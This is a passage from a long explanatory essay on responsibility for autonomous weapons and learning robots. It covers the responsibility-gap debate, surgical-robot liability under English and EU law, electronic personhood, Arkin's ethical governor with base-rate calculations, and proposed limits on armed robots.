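Sparrow gave two reasons for excusing the programmers. The first was that buyers accept the risk if they use the weapon after the manufacturer has warned them it may attack the wrong targets. This moves responsibility to the military rather than leaving no one responsible. His main reason was that blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. But programmers, unlike parents, can choose how their creation learns and keep it in a laboratory until it passes a safety test.

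Most of the replies concern the officer. When an artillery shell lands off target, we hold the officer who ordered the shot responsible, even though she didn't intend the deaths. Sparrow accepted that the same would hold for autonomous weapons if "autonomous" only meant unpredictable, so he needed the word to mean more. He wrote that the machine "could" attack the wrong target in some further sense, whose nature he admitted "must remain somewhat mysterious". The case for excusing the officer is weak because it depends on this further sense, which he couldn't explain.

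Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accepted nearly all of Sparrow's argument but thought the gap could still be closed. They proposed that a president or general could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This "blank check" responsibility would bring praise as well as blame. They compared it to the responsibility of a ship's captain, who answers for her officers' misconduct even if nobody can trace it to anything she did. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame a commander, but Champagne and Tonkens argued that it is fair if she freely accepts responsibility as a burden of high office. They concluded that if nobody is willing to accept this responsibility, nobody should deploy the robots.

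The difficulty is that consent can make it fair to punish someone without making her guilty. A father who agrees to pay his son's fines for breaking windows is not guilty of breaking them. Champagne and Tonkens replied that blame might not need a causal link in this case. They didn't really need this reply, because in their own example the person who signs also decides whether to send the robots, and that decision causally links her to the harm they do.

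A simpler reply to Sparrow is that a commander who can choose whether to deploy a dangerous weapon controls whether people face the danger, even if she doesn't control which of them it kills. She can therefore be held responsible for taking that risk. This seems right for any weapon likely to exist soon, but only if the commander had a real choice and not deploying the weapon would have been safer. It also makes her responsible only for recklessness, which is a lesser charge than massacring prisoners.

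Others would spread the responsibility more widely. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) points out that armies already divide responsibility between ranks and limit what each level may decide. He argues that if an autonomous weapon operates inside that system, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what it does. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman treats the weapon as a sophisticated tool and thinks that shared responsibility and the legal doctrine of command responsibility are together enough to determine who is to blame.

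The legal doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to machines. In international criminal law, commanders are liable if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine with no criminal intent doesn't commit a crime, so strictly speaking the commander has no crime to prevent. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander committed a crime herself, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Sharing responsibility among many people also has a practical drawback, because each has an incentive to blame the others.

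These are defects in how armies and courts assign blame, and governments could fix them. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues more broadly that the problem is not new. Long-range artillery, strategic bombing and guided missiles had already distanced the people who use force from the people it kills. The paper argues that AI accelerates this trend without changing the moral structure of war.

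### Punishing a machine

Sparrow's premise that the machine itself cannot be held responsible has held up better than his others. He accepted that an army could restrict a robot's movements, give it electric shocks, destroy it, or dock its wages if it earned any. But he thought that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and in a way that could move us to pity or remorse if we punished the wrong one. Friction in a robot's gears would not count as such suffering. A robot that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and we would have to worry about its death in battle as we do about a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending a robot.

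One objection is that a robot needn't be able to suffer to be punished, since courts punish companies, which don't feel anything. Champagne and Tonkens answered that fines work on a company because they hurt its shareholders and staff, but a robot isn't made up of people who can suffer. Another suggestion is to reprogram the robot so that it doesn't repeat the crime. They thought this was worth doing, but reprogramming leaves the original act unpunished.

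Sparrow compared his robots to child soldiers. A child can decide whom to shoot but can't fully understand what that means morally, so it would be wrong to punish the child. The adults who sent the child don't control those decisions, and Sparrow concluded that when child soldiers kill civilians, nobody is responsible. Most people would surely blame the adults, and the law does too. In its first conviction, in 2012, the International Criminal Court found the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga guilty of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he controlled what each child did, because using the children was itself the crime.

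A treaty could treat uncontrollable weapons the same way. That would give Sparrow the ban he wanted but contradict his reason for it, because the person who deployed the weapon would be responsible.

### A surgical robot injures a patient

Courts have a narrower task than the one Sparrow set himself. They often need to decide only who should pay, and they can order someone to pay without finding that person morally to blame.

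The Royal Academy's test case was a surgical robot that "has genuinely learnt from past use" and then fails. The Academy thought no one person could be the cause of such a failure, and said this had already been a barrier to introducing adaptive surgical robots. It also mentioned a simpler system, due to start trials in Europe in 2010, in which the surgeon would mark the area to treat and the machine would choose the route to it. A robot of this kind might learn, over several hundred operations, to prefer a quicker route, and then cut an artery by taking that route in its next patient.

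In England in 2009, the patient could have sued in two ways. To win a claim in negligence, she would have had to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, behaved less carefully than a reasonable person in that role, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Under product liability, she would not have had to prove carelessness. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put a 1985 European directive into British law, made a producer liable if someone was injured because its product was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect.

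The **designer** might say, as Matthias would, that nobody could have predicted the new route. This is a weak defence in negligence. In a 1963 case about a boy burned by an exploding paraffin lamp, the House of Lords decided that the kind of accident must be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. It is easily foreseeable that a surgical robot might cut something it shouldn't. The patient would still have to show what a competent designer would have done differently, such as programming the robot to keep away from major arteries or testing each new behaviour before the robot used it on anyone. Product liability falls mainly on the firm that makes the product, so a designer employed there would probably escape it.

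Product liability is the bigger threat to the manufacturer. The manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe on delivery and only became defective afterwards, which is a defence under the 1987 Act. The patient would reply that the defect was the robot's ability to learn a dangerous route, which it had from the start. This is a good reply, but no English court had settled the point.

The manufacturer might also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The English blood service tried this defence after patients caught hepatitis C from transfusions. In 2001 a judge rejected it, because the service had known that some blood carried the virus, even though it couldn't tell which bags did. A manufacturer that knows learning robots sometimes learn the wrong thing is in much the same position.

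A **programmer** employed by the manufacturer would be in the designer's position, and the firm would normally be liable for an employee's carelessness. If a separate company supplied the software, the patient could try to sue it as the producer of a component, but it was doubtful whether software on its own counted as a product. It is also unclear who programmed the fatal route, because the robot learned from past operations, and the surgeons who performed them helped to teach it, probably without knowing.

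The Academy wrote that the surgeon usually "has responsibility when things go wrong". In law she would be negligent only if no responsible body of surgeons would have done what she did. If she marked the target correctly and the robot chose the route, the patient would have to show that she was at fault in some other way, such as by using the robot on an unsuitable patient, failing to stop it in time, or not explaining that it was still learning. She would not be liable under product liability law because she isn't a producer.

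The **hospital** would have to pay for the negligence of a surgeon it employed and for its own, such as ignoring earlier near misses. It would have little product liability. In 2011, after a heated mattress burned a patient during surgery in Besançon, the European Court of Justice ruled that the product liability directive does not cover hospitals that merely use a defective product. France could still make its hospitals pay without proof of fault.

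So the patient might get nothing if everyone had been careful and the manufacturer could persuade a court that the defect arose after delivery. This gap is real but much narrower than the one Matthias described, and it concerns compensation rather than blame. Evidence may be a greater obstacle, because the patient would need to find out what the robot had learned and when. The Academy noted that autonomous systems can record their use in detail, which could make blame easier to assign than in many accidents involving people. However, the manufacturer would hold many of those records.

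A victim of an autonomous weapon would have far less chance of winning in a civil court. Champagne and Tonkens note that the US military certifies all equipment in the field as fit for service, which makes the operator, not the manufacturer, solely responsible. This helps explain why the debate about weapons has relied so heavily on criminal law and the ethics of war.

### Making the machine a legal person

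The Academy asked whether autonomous systems should count as machines or as "robotic people" whom we might blame for faults. Something can be a person in law without thinking or feeling. A company, for example, is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued.

In 1992 the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else. One objection was that an AI couldn't compensate anybody if it broke its duties. Solum replied that it could be insured, although he recognised that punishing it would be harder. A second objection was that a trustee sometimes has to use judgement in unforeseen circumstances. He treated this partly as a question about what AI systems would be able to do, so the answer could change.

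David Calverley, another American lawyer, took up the idea in 2008. He noted that companies are legal persons without being human, and asked what a machine would need to qualify. He concluded that a machine with intentions and autonomy could, at least in theory, be a legal person. This is a stricter requirement than insurance, and no machine in 2008 came close to meeting it.

The European Parliament took up the proposal in February 2017, when it passed a non-binding resolution on civil law rules for robots. The resolution asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

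More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018. They said the idea relied on an overestimate of what even the most advanced robots could do, and that the comparison with companies fails because a company has people behind it who direct it.

A more practical objection is that a robot has no money. Somebody would have to give it assets or buy it insurance, and a law could require the manufacturer or owner to insure against accidents without making the robot a person. Personhood would only add a way for the manufacturer to limit its losses to what it had put into the robot. That might encourage investment in useful machines, but it would also weaken the manufacturer's reason to make them safe. In October 2020 the Parliament changed its position and said that AI systems had no legal personality.

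Personhood wouldn't solve Sparrow's problem either. A robot with an insurance policy could pay the relatives of the soldiers it bombed, but it still couldn't suffer for what it had done.

### What EU law says now

The EU expanded producers' liability in 2024 by adopting a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It will apply to products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 rules will continue to cover older ones. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

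Several of the changes are directly relevant to the surgical robot. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This more or less reverses Matthias's conclusion, since the manufacturer is now liable partly because it built something it can't fully predict.

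The manufacturer will also find it harder to argue that the robot became defective only after delivery. It can't use that defence if the defect comes from software it controls, and it has control if it can supply updates. The defence based on the state of scientific knowledge remains available, although member states may restrict it in some circumstances.

The patient will need less evidence. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the robot was defective or that the defect injured her, provided she shows that this is likely. The manufacturer may then try to prove otherwise. These rules do not apply in England, which still uses the 1987 Act.

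In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped with claims based on fault, partly by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's proven fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims remain a matter for each country's own law. In much of Europe, the patient will probably have an easier case against the robot's manufacturer than against the surgeon.

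## Could the laws of war be programmed into an armed robot?

Ronald Arkin thought the laws of war could be programmed into an armed robot, at least well enough for it to break them less often than soldiers do. From 2006 the US Army Research Office paid him to develop what he called an artificial conscience for armed robots, and by 2009 his group had written a program that stopped a simulated aircraft from bombing a cemetery. The program required as input whether the people in the cemetery were soldiers, and his critics doubted that any machine could supply that information.

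### Why Arkin expected robots to behave better

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin compared robots with human soldiers, whose record he thought was poor. He didn't claim that robots would behave perfectly.

Arkin's most persuasive reason is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who sees a stranger holding something may shoot at once, because waiting to find out what it is could get him killed. A commander can send a robot closer to look, and if the guess is wrong, the army loses a machine. Arkin also expected robots to have better sensors than people, to combine information from more sources, and to lack the fear and anger that lead to crimes. A robot working alongside soldiers could report their violations, and he thought its presence alone might prevent some.

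He also hoped that robots would avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress notice only what fits their existing beliefs. His example was the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The case supports him better than he explained, because the ship's computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, while some of the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

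Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers came from the Army Surgeon General's 2006 report on troops in Iraq. About 10% of the soldiers and Marines in the survey admitted mistreating noncombatants, and 17% were in favour of treating all noncombatants as insurgents. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Some other answers differed between the two services:

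| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The survey supports Arkin's point about emotion, since very angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat people. It is weaker evidence about unlawful killing, because "mistreating" meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant, or unnecessarily damaging property. Clearer orders may also be a cheaper remedy than robots, since a third of the Marines and over a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their superiors had made it clear they mustn't mistreat noncombatants.

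Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, preferred that sort of remedy. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012), he wanted governments to spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails, and on better training and supervision. He also pointed out that bad behaviour by soldiers doesn't show that robots would behave better.

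Arkin also cited S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of the American soldiers he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall had the data to support this, and in any case a soldier who doesn't shoot isn't breaking the laws of war.

Arkin wrote that he was "convinced" robots could behave more ethically than soldiers, but he said it was too early to tell whether his own project would succeed. Sharkey complained that the idea of the ethical robot soldier was in the press almost every week.

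Many of the people Arkin surveyed wanted a higher standard than his. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) reported that 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life in war. Yet 59% thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an unethical order. The typical respondent was a well-educated man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the general public may well have been more hostile.

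### How the ethical governor works

Working with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, Arkin built a component that sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. He called it a governor, after the device that kept the speed of James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. When the control software proposes a lethal action, the governor either allows or blocks it.

Three things must be true before the governor will consider an attack. Someone must have authorised lethal force, there must be a military need for it, and a human must have accepted responsibility. The governor then works in this order:

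1. **Perception.** The robot's sensors and recognition software label a possible target, for example as a combatant, and attach a number, λ, for how certain the label is.
2. **Threshold.** Before the mission, the military sets a minimum certainty, τ. If λ is below τ, the robot may not fire, although it can move to get a better view.
3. **Evidence.** The governor turns what the robot knows into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone", the area where the mission allows attacks. It recalculates them each time the control software proposes an action.
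4. **Prohibitions.** The governor checks every active rule that forbids the attack. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
5. **Obligations.** It then checks the rules that require an attack, which come from the mission's rules of engagement. If none applies, it blocks the attack.
6. **Damage.** Finally, it searches for a weapon and a release position that would keep the damage to civilians and buildings acceptable. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

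So the robot fires only if λ ≥ τ, no prohibition is true, at least one obligation is true, and the expected damage is within the limit for that target.

Because the prohibitions come first, an instruction to attack every convoy can't override the rule against bombing hospitals. The fifth step makes the governor stricter than the law, which permits soldiers to attack a lawful target but doesn't require them to.

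When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the rule responsible to the robot's planning software and can warn the operator. The robot then continues its mission. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the design has the robot treat that person as a noncombatant and notify friendly forces to take a prisoner.

The governor stores the laws of war separately from the rules of engagement, and two people must authorise any change to them. But each rule has a setting that makes it active or inactive, partly so that operators can override it. The safeguard therefore depends on who has access to that setting.

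### A funeral in a cemetery

The prototype's rule on cultural property shows what happens when a programmer translates law into code. The law forbids attacks on cultural property, which includes religious buildings and historic monuments. The governor stores this as a prohibition that applies when the following is true:

`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

In the first simulated mission, an unmanned aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The team had set the control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified.

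Both halves of the condition are true, because the simulation supplies a confident identification and the governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The prohibition therefore applies, and the governor blocks the attack without checking whether the rules of engagement require it. In 2006, American forces in Afghanistan reportedly also chose not to fire on a large group of Taliban at a funeral.

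The code is cruder than the law, which protects the property itself. The code protects anyone within a certain distance of the property, and a programmer has to choose that distance.

Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, gave insurgents burying their dead as an example of people a robot shouldn't attack. The governor holds fire on the mourners because of where they are standing, whereas a person might do so because they are at a funeral. If they held the funeral in an ordinary field inside the kill zone, the cultural rule wouldn't apply, and a governor instructed to attack groups of enemy soldiers would go on to choose a weapon. Killing soldiers at a funeral isn't necessarily illegal, but many commanders would want to know about the funeral before deciding.

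### Choosing a bomb

In the second mission, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No rule prohibits attacking the convoy, and a rule of engagement requires it. The governor must then find a way to attack that does an acceptable amount of damage.

The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The team made up the probabilities, giving a 500-pound bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, a Hellfire missile 20% and a chain gun 2%. For each release position from which the weapon would hit the target, the governor checks the prohibitions again and estimates the deaths and the damage to buildings. It keeps the position with the lowest estimated harm.

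Whether that much harm is acceptable depends on a score for the target's military importance:

| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons to try, it blocks the attack. The convoy scored 2, so only low damage was acceptable. The governor rejected a release position that would have damaged the hospital, then allowed the attack from one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

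This search can miss the least harmful option because it stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result. If the bomb passes, the governor never checks whether the missile would kill fewer bystanders. Preferring the bomb may be reasonable when the missile would probably fail, but it puts destroying the target ahead of sparing civilians.

Sharkey called this kind of calculation the easy proportionality problem, and said the US military already had software for it, called Bugsplat. In his example, better software might mean that an attack near a school kills 50 children instead of 200. The hard problem is deciding whether the attack is worth any children's lives. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article that makes many of Sharkey's points, also quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that proportionality is abstract, hard to quantify and highly dependent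 on context.

The governor relies on people to solve the hard problem. They score the target and decide how much damage each score permits. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview by Weng (2017), Arkin confirmed that a human assigns the military necessity. This is less ambitious than making the machine judge, and probably safer, but a score can go out of date during a battle, as when a bridge becomes much less valuable to an attacker because the enemy has already crossed it.

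### What the simulation tested

In the two test missions, the governor applied its rules in the right order and found a permissible release position. Because the team wrote the rules and chose the scenes, this is better evidence that the program worked as designed than that it would work in a war.

The simulated aircraft identified its targets confidently in both missions. Arkin's team said they were assuming accurate identification, which they believed would eventually be possible. Nobody in the simulation tried to deceive the aircraft, for example by hiding weapons in an ambulance. The team also didn't compare the governor's decisions with those of soldiers in the same situations, so the simulation couldn't test Arkin's central claim that robots would behave better.

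### Can a machine recognise a civilian?

Sharkey thought the governor lacked the important part, a way to tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. He called it a "back-end system" because it depended on information from other systems that had yet to be invented. He overstated his case slightly when he said it had no inference engine, since the prototype did contain a simple program for applying logical rules, though it could apply them only to the labels it received.

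Sharkey gave three reasons for thinking robots couldn't label people reliably. First, their cameras and heat sensors might detect a human being but could reveal little else. Existing weapons had the same weakness. The Israeli Harpy dives onto enemy radars, but it can't tell whether a radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

Second, programmers had no definition of a civilian to work from. "If civilian, do not shoot" is a simple instruction, but the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant. Lawyers haven't settled the matter either. *Ronald C. Arkin*, Park's summary of Arkin's 2009 book, includes a comment by the human rights lawyer Sarah Knuckey about a decade of heated debate over distinction and what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. Civilians lose protection from attack while they take a direct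 part, so a programmer would have to choose a side in that debate.

The third reason was common sense. Soldiers may realise that children carrying empty rifles have been forced to do so. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly argues that a soldier can tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant only by understanding their intentions, which it says a robot "could not do". The limits of robots in 2012 do not support a claim that strong, and soldiers often misjudge intentions too.

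The protocol does help a programmer by requiring an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The governor's threshold follows the same principle, but the law doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, so someone has to choose a number.

### An illustrative calculation

A robot with an accurate classifier can still be dangerous if few of the people it sees are combatants. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot sees 10,000 people, of whom 2% are combatants, and that its classifier is right 95% of the time for each group. It would correctly identify 190 of the 200 combatants but mistake 490 noncombatants for combatants.

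| | Labelled combatant | Labelled civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Civilians | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 people the robot labels as combatants, or about 28%, are combatants. The classifier mislabels only a small share of civilians, but there are so many civilians that these mistakes outnumber the correct identifications.

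The result also depends on what λ means. If the robot reports a certainty of 95% because its classifier is usually right 95% of the time, and the threshold is 90%, all 680 people pass the governor's second step. A properly calculated certainty would account for how rare combatants are and be about 28%, so the robot would not fire. Arkin's team hadn't decided how to update this certainty when new intelligence came in, but thought the method would likely use probabilities.

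For 95% of the people it flags to be combatants, without missing any more real combatants, the classifier would have to correctly identify civilians roughly 99.9% of the time. A robot that very rarely fires would be safe without this accuracy, but an army would have little reason to buy it.

### Arkin's reply

Arkin acknowledged that finding better ways to tell combatants from noncombatants was among the "daunting problems remaining". He told Weng that his group had never meant the prototype for use in the field. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin (2014) still thought it remained to be seen how well robots could follow the laws of war, but he did not think they would need all of a human's moral faculties to match soldiers.

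His main reply was that the robots should be restricted to high-intensity combat or wars between states, and kept out of counterinsurgency. He told Weng that nobody could program all the laws of war, and that his group had never tried. It had looked for the rules relevant to particular jobs, such as clearing a building or finding a sniper.

This is a good reply to the calculation. If 90% of the people in an area are combatants, the same classifier is right about more than 99% of those it flags. Sparrow argued in 2007 against using autonomous weapons at all. He later conceded in *Robots and Respect* that the ethical argument for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, though he still thought there was something wrong with it.

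However, Sharkey said that the whole point of robot weapons was to help fight insurgents, and Arkin's restriction would exclude that use. Clearing buildings is also a strange choice for an easy case, since in a city there may be families inside.

Arkin could also reply that a robot can take the time to look again, while a soldier under fire may not have time for even one careful look. If the robot in the example takes a second look at the 680 people it flagged, and the second look is also right 95% of the time, about 88% of those it flags twice will be combatants. A third look would raise this to about 99%.

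This only works if the mistakes are independent. A shovel that looks like a rifle to one camera will probably look like a rifle to the next. Seeing the man from another angle, or watching him start to dig, would help more than repeating the same test.

The most important part of Arkin's case is the comparison with human soldiers. A soldier who was right 90% of the time would misidentify 980 of the 9,800 civilians, twice as many as the robot. By Arkin's standard the robot would be an improvement, even though most of the people it flagged were civilians. But nobody had measured either error rate under battlefield conditions, and the comparison assumes that the soldier and the robot would fire equally readily. A soldier who doubts his judgement can decide not to shoot, while the robot would need a well-chosen threshold to hold fire when it was uncertain.

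### Guilt as a number

Arkin's wider design included software for learning from mistakes. Before an attack, the robot predicts the damage. If the actual damage is worse than predicted, a variable called guilt increases, which makes the robot less likely to use that weapon in similar circumstances. Once guilt passes a maximum, the robot stops attacking altogether.

Sharkey compared this to a thermostat that turns off the heating when a room gets warm enough. "Guilt" suggests that the robot understands its responsibilities, and he thought "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. He also objected to "ethical" and "humane", because these words could lead politicians to think robots were capable of moral reasoning.

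He was right about the name, but a weapon that stops working after unexpected civilian deaths could still be useful. Its weakness is that it reacts only after people have died, and only if someone or something reports the damage correctly.

Arkin's group deliberately kept the robot from learning new kinds of target during a mission, because they feared it would generalise from one target to others. This makes Matthias's responsibility gap less of a worry, because people choose the target types and fix them in advance.

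### Other ways of teaching machines ethics

Wallach and Allen described the main options in *Moral Machines*. A top-down approach starts with a moral theory or a set of rules, such as Kant's ethics or the Ten Commandments, and turns it into a program. A bottom-up approach lets the machine learn good behaviour from experience, roughly as a child does, with feedback on what it does well or badly. A hybrid approach combines the two.

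Top-down rules are easier to inspect, but they can be vague or contradictory. Machines that learn can handle situations nobody wrote a rule for, but it's harder to know what they have learned. Wallach and Allen expected that a sophisticated machine would need both. They suggested virtue ethics as one model, because people can describe virtues in general terms but mostly acquire them through practice.

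The ethical governor is a clear example of the top-down approach, and Arkin's guilt software adds a little learning to it. Arkin had an advantage over most people in machine ethics because governments had already agreed on the laws of war, so he didn't have to choose a moral theory. But in the UNODA chapter he acknowledged the usual difficulties with encoding ethical rules: the rules are abstract, their conditions mean different things in different contexts, and it often isn't clear which of two conflicting rules should take priority. The lawyer Philip Alston, whose comments appear in Park's summary, thought that reducing the laws of war to formulae was far more problematic than Arkin's work suggested.

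Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to get the rules from examples. In the mid-2000s they worked on a medical dilemma in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. They described each case by how far each choice would respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. They then gave a learning program a few cases on which medical ethicists agreed.

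The program looked for a principle that would produce the ethicists' answers. The principle it found was that the health worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or sacrifice a great deal of benefit. People can read this principle and argue about it, unlike the contents of a neural network.

The Andersons' method needs cases on which experts agree and someone to describe those cases correctly. The laws of war have some easy cases, such as a baby or a soldier who has surrendered, but experts disagree about a farmer who sometimes carries messages for insurgents. People gave the program its scores for autonomy and harm, much as the simulation supplied the governor's labels.

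Later projects faced the same problem or avoided it. Arkin adapted his governor for a small robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease and their carers get on better, using rules from occupational therapy manuals. He told Weng that the hard part was recognising when someone's dignity was under threat. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School used ethical constraints to keep an unmanned submarine out of forbidden areas, which is much easier because a map can show them. In 2017 Arkin thought that ethical software might be ready for the battlefield in "a decade or two".

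### What has changed by 2026

Some of Sharkey's technical objections are now outdated. In 2009 he wrote that face recognition in laboratories didn't work on moving people, and in 2012 he thought that even limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to fifty years. Software now routinely recognises faces and tracks people in live video. The lack of a definition also matters less, because modern systems mostly learn categories from examples.

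A system that learns to recognize combatants from examples needs correctly labeled training pictures, but after many attacks on insurgents nobody knows for certain who the dead were. If the labels are unreliable, the system's measured accuracy will be too. The governor's readable rules would be little help if the classification that triggered them came from a network that nobody could interpret.

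A human in the loop might not catch the errors. In the invented example above, the person supervising the classifier would receive 680 names or images, 490 of them civilians. She could correct the list only if she had information the classifier lacked and enough time to use it.

Recent legal work has questioned whether the machine itself needs to distinguish civilians from combatants. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts the usual definition of an autonomous weapon but notes that it covers ordinary systems that have existed for decades. He wants critics to focus on actual problems instead of "phantom concerns" based on misunderstandings of technology and military operations.

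The breadth of that definition weakens the claim that no autonomous weapon can comply with the principle of distinction. The Phalanx gun can't recognise a civilian, but a ship's crew far out at sea can lawfully use it against incoming missiles. The crew applies the rule by deciding where and when to switch the gun on. People need to program a robot to recognise civilians only if they send it where civilians might be present.

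Sharkey had made a similar concession in 2009 about the BLU-108, an American munition that releases warheads with heat and laser sensors to find vehicles. The warheads would hit a bus as readily as a tank, but Sharkey accepted that the weapon could stay within the law if a human aimed it accurately, because it searches only the area within 820 feet of it. He worried more about robots that could keep searching for as long as their fuel or batteries lasted, since a commander who knew who was in the area at launch might not know who was there several hours later.

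## What limits on armed robots were proposed, and who supported them?

The proposals ranged from careful testing to an international ban. Researchers paid by the US Navy wanted armies to test armed robots thoroughly and introduce them gradually. The US Air Force wanted political and military leaders to answer the legal and ethical questions before they let a machine decide to kill. A Navy engineer would have allowed robots to attack weapons, but not people, without human approval. Others wanted a human to approve every attack, and a small committee of academics wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons.

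The people behind these proposals knew one another's work. Peter Asaro, who helped found the committee, had consulted on the Navy-funded report, according to the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009). In the Navy-funded report, Lin and colleagues thanked Arkin, Sharkey, Sparrow and the Navy engineer for helpful discussions.

### Test thoroughly and introduce gradually

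Lin and colleagues wanted to guide research on military robots without delaying it. They agreed with Arkin that robots might save soldiers' lives and reduce war crimes. But they thought it short-sighted that the Pentagon's 2007 roadmap for unmanned systems never used the word "ethics", and they feared that accidents or a public backlash could disrupt the research.

They listed many risks besides mistaken identity. An enemy might hack a robot, or capture one intact and copy it. Politicians might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers would die. Soldiers might trust one another less with a robot recording everything they did, and robots on patrol might turn an occupied population against the army that sent them.

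Lin and colleagues also feared that armed systems could start a fatal chain reaction too fast for anyone to stop. A regional power grid had failed in a similar way in the summer of 2003, when a single fallen tree set off a chain of automatic shutdowns that cut power to tens of millions of people in the US and Canada. Engineers had almost no time to intervene.

They recommended rigorous testing and a gradual introduction, which the Pentagon called "crawl-walk-run". They also wanted the military to disclose more of its plans, and more work on who would be responsible for accidents. Until robots could reliably identify their targets, they suggested exploring some restrictions:

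- use lethal robots only inside a "kill box", an area set aside for attacks
- let robots target only other machines or weapons
- leave out any self-defence mechanism, so that robots can afford to be more cautious
- give robots only non-lethal or less lethal weapons until they prove reliable

These were ideas for further study, so the report would not have forbidden any kind of robot for good.

Lin and colleagues set a modest standard for armed robots, but they stated it in two different ways. At the start of their report, they wanted a machine that "performs better than humans do on the battlefield", especially in avoiding war crimes. In their conclusions, they asked only that robots act at least as ethically as soldiers. A robot that committed as many crimes as a soldier would meet the second standard but not the first. They considered even the lower standard a daunting challenge, because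 a robot would have to distinguish combatants from civilians.

Both versions of the test leave out how often an army would use its robots. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers wrongly kill a civilian in 2% of their attacks and robots do so in 1%. An army that makes 1,000 attacks with soldiers will wrongly kill a civilian in 20 of them. If robots are so cheap and safe to use that the army makes 3,000 attacks with them instead, it will do so in 30. Lin and colleagues recognised that robots could make wars more likely, but their test doesn't account for this.

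Testing also has limits. Lin and colleagues described a "first-generation problem", in which nobody would know exactly what mistakes autonomous robots make until the robots had made them. Introducing the robots gradually would reduce the number of victims, but the first victims would in effect be part of the test. Lin and colleagues' own framework for judging risk includes whether the people exposed to it have consented, and civilians in a war zone haven't.

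They considered halting research as a precaution but decided against it, because many of the dangers didn't seem imminent enough. They also thought a country that banned autonomous robots on its own would only handicap itself. They did not rule out an international agreement, and thought new treaties would probably be needed to deal with the spread of these weapons.

Sharkey had warned that the military might cite ethicists' work as a reason to press ahead without dealing with the risks. Lin and colleagues replied that outsiders would easily notice if defence organisations ignored expert advice. They admitted that by then it could be too late for anyone the robots had harmed.

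### Settle the ethics first

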